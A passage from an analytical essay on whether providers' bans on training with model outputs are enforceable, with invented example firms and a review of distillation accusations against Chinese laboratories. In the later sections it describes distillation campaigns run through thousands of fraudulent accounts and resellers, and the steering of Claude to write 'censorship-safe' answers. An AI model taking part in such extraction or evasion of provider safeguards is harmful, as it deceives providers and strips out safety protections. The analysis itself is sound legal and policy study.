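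The ban on using replies to build a competing model is a promise about conduct, so it still binds a customer who owns the replies. Firm A can share or delete its replies, but it would break its promise to the provider by using them to build such a model. Firm B downloaded the dataset from a public site and has made no such promise.

OpenAI attaches no condition to the assignment, so a customer who breaks section 3.3(e) still owns the output. Anthropic's assignment is "subject to Customer's compliance" with its terms. The difference could matter most to firm B, because a contract generally binds only its parties, while copyright can also be enforced against people outside the contract. If firm A broke the terms, Anthropic could argue that it kept its rights in the replies and can enforce them against anyone who copies the dataset.

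That argument has weaknesses. In the same section, Anthropic agrees without any such condition that the customer owns its outputs, and disclaims any rights it receives in them. The assignment also covers only rights that exist, and there may be none. The section doesn't settle whether a later breach undoes an earlier assignment, which matters if firm A complied while it generated the replies and broke the terms a year afterwards. The condition creates a risk for people who reuse such data, but it isn't a clear basis for a claim against them.

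OpenAI excludes the speech that ChatGPT produces in voice conversations from the output rights it assigns to customers. It limits that speech to non-commercial use and forbids users to distribute it as a standalone recording. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict. A firm that built a dataset from this speech would not own the speech or have permission to use it that way.

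### Open-weight licences

A developer that runs downloaded model weights on its own machines needs no account, and its obligations come from the licence on the weights. Some of these licences also restrict how people use outputs.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. This was stricter than OpenAI's clause in that it applied even to models that didn't compete with Meta's. In July 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule. A developer may now train another model on Llama's outputs, but if it distributes that model, the name must begin with "Llama".

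The naming rule depends on people knowing where their data came from. If Llama 3.1 had written firm A's replies, firm B could lawfully train a chatbot on them and release it under a name such as "Llama-B". But if A's dataset card didn't mention Llama 3.1, B would have no reason to choose such a name and would unknowingly break a condition that was easy to meet.

Under its terms for Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models, Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs, and the outputs are not "Model Derivatives". But a model becomes a Model Derivative if its developer trains it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma, and the definition expressly includes training on synthetic data. Anyone who distributes such a model has to pass on Google's use restrictions and a copy of the terms.

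Gemma's conditions would thus not apply to the file of 50,000 replies, but they might apply to firm B's chatbot once it is trained on that file. Much depends on the words "in order to". The conditions seem to cover a developer that wants Gemma's manner and skill, but probably not one that uses 500 Gemma replies to teach a model a file format. Many uses fall between these two, and it is less clear whether the conditions cover them.

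DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice with copies of it. The licence has no rule about outputs, and DeepSeek added a statement that users may distil the model. But the first version of DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, came under the company's own licence, with use restrictions that extend to models trained on V3's outputs. A record that gives only "DeepSeek" as the teacher therefore doesn't show which conditions apply.

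The licence on R1's weights doesn't replace a cloud platform's terms, so a firm that buys R1's replies from the platform has to check both.

Even when a licence permits training on a model's outputs, those outputs may carry values the developer doesn't want. R1's licence plainly allows its use as a teacher for Olmo 3, but the Allen Institute still filtered out Chinese political values from its data. Bans by American providers give open developers a reason to choose teachers like R1, regardless of those teachers' dispositions.

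### Rules that affect research

Terms other than competing-model clauses also matter to alignment researchers. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, entered each clause in a table and checked the other four companies' terms against it. Of the 15 broad categories of rule in their summary, Anthropic's terms include all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7.

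These counts partly reflect the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings, and a company with one vague sentence on a subject gets the same mark as one with a page of detail. No category covers competing models.

Davidson and colleagues identify ordinary research that providers' terms seem to forbid. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, and OpenAI restricts classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Such classification is a large part of computational social science. Psychologists often deceive participants with ethical approval, but several providers forbid users to pass a chatbot off as a person. The researchers also conclude that the terms would prohibit independent work on how easily users can get past a model's safeguards.

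The study proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on existing academic licences for proprietary software and datasets, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. It did not include interviews with affected researchers, so it shows what the wording appears to rule out, not how often anyone has given up a project because of it. The addendum would suit alignment research well if it also covered training on outputs. If it allowed sensitive topics but left the competing-model clauses unchanged, it would not help a laboratory that wants to train a student model.

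### Four cases

The table classifies four projects under the terms for API customers, assuming the customer has no special permission. These classifications are interpretations of the terms' wording, and no court has confirmed them.

| Project | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier for internal use | Allowed | Unclear, probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
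| Published dataset of refusals | Unclear | Unclear, with more risk | Unclear | Allowed |
| General chatbot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| University alignment experiment | Unclear | Forbidden without authorization | Unclear | Allowed |

**Toxicity classifier.** A firm has a hosted model label comments as abusive or harmless, trains a small classifier on the labels and uses it only on its own website. OpenAI's Permitted Exception describes almost exactly this use. Anthropic's help page allows content categorisation, but its Usage Policy requires authorization for training any model, and the problem of using the labels as training targets remains. Anthropic seems unlikely to object, but the firm would be relying on the help page. Under Google's terms, the firm has to argue that a filter doesn't compete with the Gemini API, which seems right.

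Firm A publishes a dataset of a hosted model's refusals of dangerous requests so that others can train on it. Firm A hasn't trained a model, and section 3.3(e) doesn't mention helping others to do so. The agreement also requires a customer to control its "End Users", but OpenAI defines these as people who use the customer's account or its applications, so the term doesn't cover someone who downloads the dataset. OpenAI could still argue that producing training data is part of developing a model.

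Anthropic has a stronger case because D.4 covers support for a third party's attempt. A dataset that firm A advertises as material for new chatbots fits that description much better than one it publishes for studying refusals. Firm A could reduce the risk by restricting reuse in the dataset's licence. Stanford did something similar in 2023 when it limited Alpaca to academic research, citing OpenAI's terms as one reason.

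To collect the refusals, Firm A has to send dangerous requests, and Anthropic forbids users from intentionally bypassing its safeguards by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Firm A wants the model to refuse, but some of its prompts may produce harmful outputs anyway, and its traffic could look much like an attack in the provider's logs.

**General chatbot.** If firm A, which holds the account, trains a general chatbot on the replies, it breaches the American providers' terms. Firm B never agreed to those terms, so its position is different. Even if B is an OpenAI customer for another purpose, OpenAI's restriction may not cover A's dataset. OpenAI defines output as what the service returns to the customer's own inputs, and a separate clause excludes responses generated for other users. Anthropic's Usage Policy refers to "outputs" without that definition, so an Anthropic customer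 in B's position would be less safe.

**University experiment.** A laboratory collects 10,000 replies from a hosted model, trains a small open-weight model on them to test whether a political slant transfers, and publishes the measurements. None of the American terms discussed here has a general exception for research. Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, whether the experiment is allowed depends on whether a weak model that nobody outside the laboratory uses can "compete". The natural reading is that it cannot, but the small model is the same general type of text generator as the provider's product, and releasing its weights would make that reading harder to defend.

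Anthropic's wording is clearer. Its Usage Policy prohibits training of any kind without authorization, and its help page lists models for open-ended text generation among the prohibited uses. The laboratory would therefore need Anthropic's permission before it started training.

Some alignment experiments would also come under a newer kind of rule, such as Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A laboratory that repeated Conmy's distress experiment with Claude could argue that the research required this treatment, but the policy doesn't define "needless".

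## Can providers enforce those terms?

Providers can and do close the accounts of customers who break their terms. It is unknown whether they could also win damages or an injunction (a court order to stop). As of early December 2026, no provider of a general-purpose hosted model appears to have sued anyone for training on its outputs, and no court appears to have ruled on a competing-model clause. Lawyers therefore have to predict the outcome from cases about song lyrics, telephone listings and insurance quotes.

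Henderson and Lemley (2025) make the most detailed prediction. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, they argue that competing-model clauses are the least likely of the providers' terms to survive in court. In their view, a provider has no copyright in its model's outputs, so it has to rely on contract, and federal copyright law may block the contract claim. Even a valid contract wouldn't bind firm B, which never agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley also think courts should refuse to enforce these clauses, so they are arguing for this outcome as well as predicting it. Other lawyers think a provider has a good case against a customer who lied to get access, and at least an arguable one against a customer who knowingly broke its promise.

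### Copyright in the replies

American copyright protects only works with a human author. In guidance from 2023, the US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style chooses the subject, but the software determines the rhymes and words, so the office won't register the poem. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the courts confirmed that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

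Firm A is more likely than the provider to hold any copyright in the 50,000 replies, because it may have written inventive prompts or heavily edited the results. The provider could try to claim copyright in the model's weights instead. Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify, because an automated process sets them. Even if they do qualify, neither A nor B copied them.

Without a copyright to enforce against strangers, the provider mainly has its customer's promise.

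### Contract and preemption

Firm A probably can't deny that it made a contract. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, and firm A needed an account to use the API. The result can differ for someone who never logs in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without using an account.

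Firm A's better defence is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law in certain areas. Contract law in the United States is state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces any state-law right equivalent to one of the exclusive rights in copyright, such as the right to control copying. Most courts ask whether the state-law claim requires proof of an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

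Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough to keep copyright law from preempting a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the buyer of a database of telephone listings broke a licence that prohibited commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence even though copyright didn't protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright restricts everyone. On that view, copyright law almost never preempts a contract claim.

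The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of violating the site's terms by copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use, which copyright law already governs.

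Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation, because a provider, like Genius, would be using its terms to control text in which it has no copyright. They say the Sixth Circuit agrees with the Second, and that the Ninth may too. The Ninth covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Many other courts follow *ProCD* instead.

The comparison with Genius is less secure for two reasons. First, Section 301 can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect if it is of a kind that copyright covers, such as written text. Henderson and Lemley think this includes machine-written text, but no court has decided the question. Second, Google displayed the lyrics themselves, whereas firm B uses the replies to adjust a model's weights and may never show them to anyone. A provider could therefore argue that its clause restricts a use rather than copying.

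In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026), a former corporate intellectual property lawyer, argues that trained weights are not "derivative works" under copyright law because what a model learns is functional. He concludes that courts should look harder at contracts that give companies exclusive control over learning, because Congress deliberately left learning unprotected. But a provider could use the same premise to argue that a ban on training isn't equivalent to any right in copyright, so section 301 doesn't preempt it.

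Firm A would then need conflict preemption, a broader form of the doctrine that displaces state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup applied it in a case against a company that had collected and sold public posts from X. He found that X's terms would let the platform exclude people from content it didn't own, override their right to fair use (copying that the law permits without the owner's consent), and restrict material that Congress meant to leave free. Henderson and Lemley think all three objections apply to competing-model clauses.

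That argument is promising for firm A, but it rests largely on the decision of one trial judge, Alsup. He was also concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from a contract negotiated between sophisticated parties. His reasoning would be less helpful to a large customer that negotiated its agreement.

Anthropic has itself argued for preemption. Reddit sued the company for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. According to Variant's *License to Distill*, the federal court disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. The ruling helps any provider that wants to enforce its own terms. But it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that copyright law displaces Reddit's terms but not its own. Variant is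 an investment firm that sees distillation as a counterweight to the largest laboratories, so it has a stake in the question.

### Competition law

A court could also refuse to enforce the clause because it restricts competition. A company may usually decline to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals with everyone on condition that they don't compete with it. Henderson and Lemley think clauses against competing models may fail for that reason.

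A related doctrine, copyright misuse, stops an owner from using a copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its licence forbade the customer to develop competing software for 99 years. This defence may not help firm A, however, because it applies to copyright claims and the provider would probably sue for breach of contract.

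California voids many agreements not to compete, a rule Henderson and Lemley also cite. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that a restraint between businesses is void only if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. Under federal antitrust law, firm A would have to show that the clause harms competition in the market as a whole, which Variant thinks may be difficult when several laboratories sell similar models. Both questions would require expensive evidence about the market, so a small firm couldn't count on settling them early.

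### Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. For years, some courts treated a breach of a website's terms as exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who may use a system doesn't violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Firm A paid for its replies and received them through its own account, so it has a good defence to a claim under the Act even if it always intended to train a rival.

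The answer may change if firm A returns under a false name after the provider bans it. Variant reports that, in web-scraping cases, courts have accepted that returning after a ban can be unauthorized access. The provider would still have to prove a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that amount.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. It is a poor fit for model replies because they probably aren't copyrighted and the provider hands them over willingly. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's safety guardrails isn't circumvention under the Act.

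Providers might also sue for interference with their servers, but California law requires actual harm to the equipment or to the owner's use of it. That harm may be hard to show when the servers are answering a customer's paid requests, as they are meant to do.

### The case for the providers

A provider doesn't need copyright to hold firm A to a promise. In a court that follows *ProCD*, firm A may be liable simply because it accepted the terms, understood them and broke them. Preemption is also a weaker defence when the broken term concerns access, such as a ban on false account details, shared credentials or resale, because these terms deal with honesty and security rather than copying.

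Legal Layer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, argues that some distillation is also theft of trade secrets. The secret would be the model's learned behaviour, as encoded in its weights, and the distiller would extract it through the model's replies. Federal law lets people discover secrets by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. But Legal Layer argues that this right belongs to someone who holds the product free of restrictions, like the buyer of a machine. An API customer never has the model, and receives its outputs only on stated conditions. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a contract that banned reverse engineering.

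Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* also argues that extracting a hosted model's abilities looks less like taking apart a purchased product and more like taking something the owner decided not to release, because the owner sells the model's answers but keeps the model.

The claim is stronger if the customer deceived the provider. Trade secret law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation and electronic espionage. A firm that opens hundreds of accounts under false names, or hides where its requests come from, would struggle to describe its work as honest study.

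The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. A competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website and rebuild much of the database behind it. The court held that the database as a whole could be a trade secret even though anyone could obtain a single quote, and that collecting quotes on a scale no person could manage might be improper. The defendants were later found liable, and an appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

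Legal Layer concedes that distillation differs from the copying in *Compulife*. The bots in that case copied a database record by record, while a student model learns to imitate behaviour from examples. Inferring how a product works from what it does is close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering, and no court has extended *Compulife* to cover it. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law. It also warns that the concept of theft would have no limit if it included every breach of a provider's terms.

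The dispute therefore depends on two questions that courts haven't answered: whether behaviour visible in outputs can be a trade secret, and whether breaching a contract is enough to make the method of learning it improper. The second question matters less when a customer used fake accounts, because the deception may be improper even if the breach alone isn't. An honest customer using its own account has the stronger argument on both questions.

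### Claims against firm A and firm B

Suppose that firm A opened its account honestly. The table gives the provider's likely options under American law.

| Option | Against firm A | Against firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Possible, if publishing the set broke the terms | None, unless B's own contract covers other people's outputs |
| Copyright | Very weak | Very weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak, but stronger if A used deception | Weaker still, unless B knew of a theft |
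| Anti-hacking law | Weak, unless A returned after a ban | None |
| Closing an account | Available | Available only if B is a customer |

The contract claim against firm A is uncertain because A published data but trained no model. Anthropic has an easier argument than OpenAI because its terms are worded more broadly, and evidence that A made the dataset at B's request would help either provider.

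The provider would then have to show what it lost. Firm A paid the normal price for every reply. The provider could claim the business it lost to B's chatbot, but it would have to separate the effect of these replies from the effect of everything else B did, including training on the other 95 per cent of its examples. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the contract claim failed partly because the only losses X pleaded came from the collection and sale of data, which copyright law governs, and not from the access itself. An injunction might make A take the file down, but it wouldn't retrieve the copies others have downloaded.

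Firm B has the stronger position because it made no promise to the provider, a defence called lack of privity. Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions against later holders of a physical object or a copy of some software, but Henderson and Lemley see no similar basis for text that the provider has disclaimed and delivered without conditions attached to the file. The provider faces the same difficulty if B bought the replies from a reseller. It might be able to sue the reseller, but to hold B liable it would need evidence that the two worked together.

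A trade secret claim could in principle reach firm B without a contract, because the law covers people who knew, or had reason to know, that someone else took a secret by improper means. Legal Layer considers this extremely difficult to prove about a public dataset, especially after others have cleaned and repackaged it. In the example, there may have been no improper means. B's position would be weaker if the dataset card listed thousands of fake accounts as the source of the replies.

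The rule can discourage publishers from documenting where their data came from. Naming the teacher model helps users judge the data's values, but it also gives the provider evidence against the publisher and puts users on notice, so a firm worried only about lawsuits might prefer a vague dataset card.

The provider could also ask the site that hosts the dataset to remove it, but the usual takedown notice relies on copyright. Meta sent such notices in 2023 when people posted copies of its Llama weights. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, as the copies spread and some recipients disputed the notices.

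Doubts about copyright also weaken open-weight licences. Copying ordinary software without permission infringes copyright, so the owner can sue a user who ignores the licence. If copyright does not protect model weights, their developer cannot sue on that basis, and someone who downloads an unofficial copy may not have accepted any contract either. Meta might therefore struggle to enforce its Llama naming rule against such a person.

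### Outside the United States

Preemption under section 301 is an American doctrine, so firm A couldn't rely on it in a European court applying European law. European law may be more favourable to providers on this point. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that forbade it. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's database right protects a database, the EU's database rules don't stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. National contract law still decides whether a particular restriction is valid.

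Legal Layer notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, like American law, allows reverse engineering but lets a contract forbid it. Training data comes under a separate law, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows anyone to analyse lawfully accessible works by computer, including for commercial training, unless the owner has reserved its rights in a suitable form. This exception doesn't cover access gained with fraudulent credentials, so, as in the United States, a firm that lied to get its data is in a worse position than one that paid for it honestly.

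Karim (2026), who teaches business law in Malaysia, reaches a similar conclusion in *Stealing the mind of a machine*. He notes that most copyright offices reject works without a human author, and he sees contract as the main area of dispute. But he relies mostly on American cases, which shows how little law exists on the subject elsewhere.

A favourable ruling can be useless if the defendant is abroad. In Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, the commercial litigator Sarah Tishler says much of the disputed distillation happens outside the United States and would be very hard to address in an American court. This applies especially to the Chinese laboratories that American providers accuse of using fake accounts. Providers may have their strongest case against these laboratories, but they have little prospect of collecting any money.

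### Why providers have not sued

A provider that sued over its competing-model clause could lose and set a precedent against itself. Winning might also hurt it. The large laboratories trained their models on text from websites, many of which now have terms that forbid training. If courts enforce the laboratories' terms, website owners will ask the courts to enforce theirs. Henderson and Lemley think this is one reason providers have preferred to leave the question open.

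Two American lawsuits are closer to the issue than the older cases. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a suit filed on 26 February 2025, in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a Canadian rival of trade secret theft and breach of contract for extracting information from its system. LawAI also mentions a recent trade secret claim based on jailbreaking (using prompts that defeat a model's restrictions), which settled before a court reached the merits.

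The other lawsuit, described in Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), concerns human-made data. The legal publisher Fastcase had licensed data to Alexi, which used it with AI models to write legal research memos. Fastcase decided that this went beyond the licence, ended the agreement and sued. Alexi asked for an emergency order restoring its access, saying that it would lose customers, but on 18 December 2025 the court refused because the harm was too speculative. The ruling didn't decide who had read the licence correctly, but it left Alexi without updated data while the case continued, so Fastcase already had much of what an injunction would have given it.

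Some disputes may also never appear in public court records. Many standard contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disagreements to a private decision-maker instead of a judge. OpenAI's terms for individual users in the United States have long included one. Arbitrators usually don't publish their decisions and don't set precedents, so a provider could pursue a customer this way without the public learning of it or the law becoming clearer.

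### Enforcement without a court

A provider can suspend an account quickly and cheaply, without first proving anything to a judge. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Later that year, it threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training a student model. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies have also threatened researchers over unwelcome results, accusing them of distilling the models they studied. A laboratory that needs a model for its next experiment may give in to such a threat even if the provider's claim would fail in court.

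Providers look for distillation in their usage records. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Anthropic linked one campaign to a Chinese laboratory through request metadata and other technical traces. It also says that laboratories use resellers to get around Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China. A provider can close a reseller's accounts even if it could never win a lawsuit against the laboratory using them.

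Legitimate work can look similar. A company testing its own product may automatically send thousands of nearly identical requests and save every answer. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on an anonymous complaint posted to the forum Hacker News on 24 November 2026. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise, although it trained no models. They suspected that automated tests had caused the accusation.

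The complaint is unproved. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message or add anything to the discussion, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 26 November. The complaint therefore doesn't show how often Anthropic wrongly accuses customers or whether it normally allows them 24 hours.

Some commenters suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software. A thief's requests appear in the provider's records under the customer's name, and Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity on its account. Cornelißen recommends separate keys for live products and tests, and recording what each key is for. With such records, a wrongly accused customer could at least show which program sent the requests.

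## What are the distillation disputes about, and are the bans justified?

The complaint on Hacker News is unusual because it came from a customer. In most public disputes over distillation, an American provider or the US government accuses a Chinese laboratory of opening accounts under false names and collecting millions of replies. The evidence that Chinese laboratories have trained on American models' outputs is fairly strong, although much of it comes from company records that outsiders can't check. It is less clear how much this training helped them.

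The arguments for the bans are strong when applied to customers who lie to get access. They are weaker as a defence of competing-model clauses, which also bind honest paying customers and alignment researchers.

### The accusations

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that left out the training data. OpenAI soon said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid, but it didn't publish the evidence. An essay from that month, *Live by the free-content-for-training sword*, mentions that the outputs could also have come from web pages collected for training, since people post chatbot replies all over the web.

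Anthropic made a far more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

Some of Anthropic's evidence is quite specific. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched request data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the records. Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, complained in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that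 the company's claims had too few facts behind them to be fully believable.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, reports 28.8 million exchanges and nearly 25,000 accounts, which would make the alleged campaign the largest known.

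On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named six companies. The table lists the agencies' allegations, as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, beside the counts from Anthropic's February and June accusations.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the US agencies alleged |
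|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Collection of written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
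| StepFun | No count | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | No count | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies added that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops well short of alleging that Beijing ordered them.

The evidence that outsiders can check comes mostly from Chinese documents. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 of them, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements, and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the outputs of American ones. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

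Chinese officials have rejected the accusations but also defended distillation. In April, the embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September, an embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. But Reuters reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, which is an argument that the conduct is acceptable rather than a denial that it happened. None of the six companies responded when journalists asked about the advisory.

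ByteDance, a large Chinese company, may not have distilled rival models. Stan repeats a report by The Information that in 2023, long before the US threatened sanctions, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to do so. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation.

### What did the laboratories take?

The accusations concern the use of model outputs, not the theft of weights or source code. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a distiller never enters the provider's systems and sees only what the model returns. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that distillation is now commonly used to make synthetic training data.

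In the invented case, firms A and B make and use such data, as the Allen Institute did openly when it had GPT-4o write and rate data for Tülu 3. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Washington think tank IAPS distinguishes attacks from other distillation by the intent to extract a model's capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. That definition helps sort cases, but it can't help justify the terms because it takes them for granted.

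Most of the requests Anthropic described were for skills such as coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. Two of DeepSeek's requests were, or could have been, for alignment data.

First, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria). Claude served as the reward model in reinforcement learning, so its grades determined which answers the student would learn to prefer. Anthropic didn't publish the rubrics, so it's unclear how many of Claude's values passed to the student this way. Few would have if the rubrics covered only mathematics, but many could have if they covered tone, honesty or harm.

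Second, DeepSeek had Claude produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, including questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, the customer, DeepSeek, decided what the replies should avoid, and Claude supplied the wording. A student model trained on them would learn a disposition that Anthropic never chose and presumably dislikes, and tracing the text to Claude would not reveal where that disposition came from.

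Anthropic didn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were political, but the number needn't have been large. In Conmy's experiment, 660 prompts about China were enough to change how often a student model denied documented facts.

### How much did it help?

The US agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic says the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

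Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to published Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original.

Sokhansanj makes a similar argument from Anthropic's numbers. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's best. The September advisory, which appeared two months after his article, weakens this argument because if DeepSeek also collected outputs from Gemini, GPT and Grok, its exchanges with Claude may be a small part of the total.

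If each exchange had become one training example, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would equal about a sixth of Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data, and MiniMax's would be more than five times the size of the fine-tuning set for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model. Judging by volume alone, DeepSeek's use looks like a modest supplement to other training data, while MiniMax's could have supplied a whole post-training programme.

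There is also some evidence of how distilling less affects laboratories. Z.AI planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. ByteDance reportedly accepted that its ban would slow its progress, and several of the smaller companies that Anthropic accused have since overtaken it.

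Both cases suggest that distillation saves significant time, but neither reliably shows how much. One relies on an anonymous source, and ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways.

### What governments have done

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about suspected distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

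In the same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Chinese companies that they could face financial sanctions and be placed on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms named on it. Late that month, the state-run newspaper China Daily responded with its own warning in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US government had not put any company on the list over distillation by 15 October. The licensing rule for chips in overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November, may slow Chinese companies,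 but it limits their computing power, not their use of model outputs.

Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance who thinks American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear claim. Fudan University's centre for AI governance sees the campaign as an extension of older American complaints about stolen technology, and expects future controls to target models and algorithms more directly.

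### Lost safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a student is unlikely to keep its teacher's protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The experiments described earlier partly support this, since a student learns few refusals from data that contains few dangerous questions. A provider can also monitor use of a hosted model and close the accounts of people who misuse it. It can't do either for a student on somebody else's servers, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

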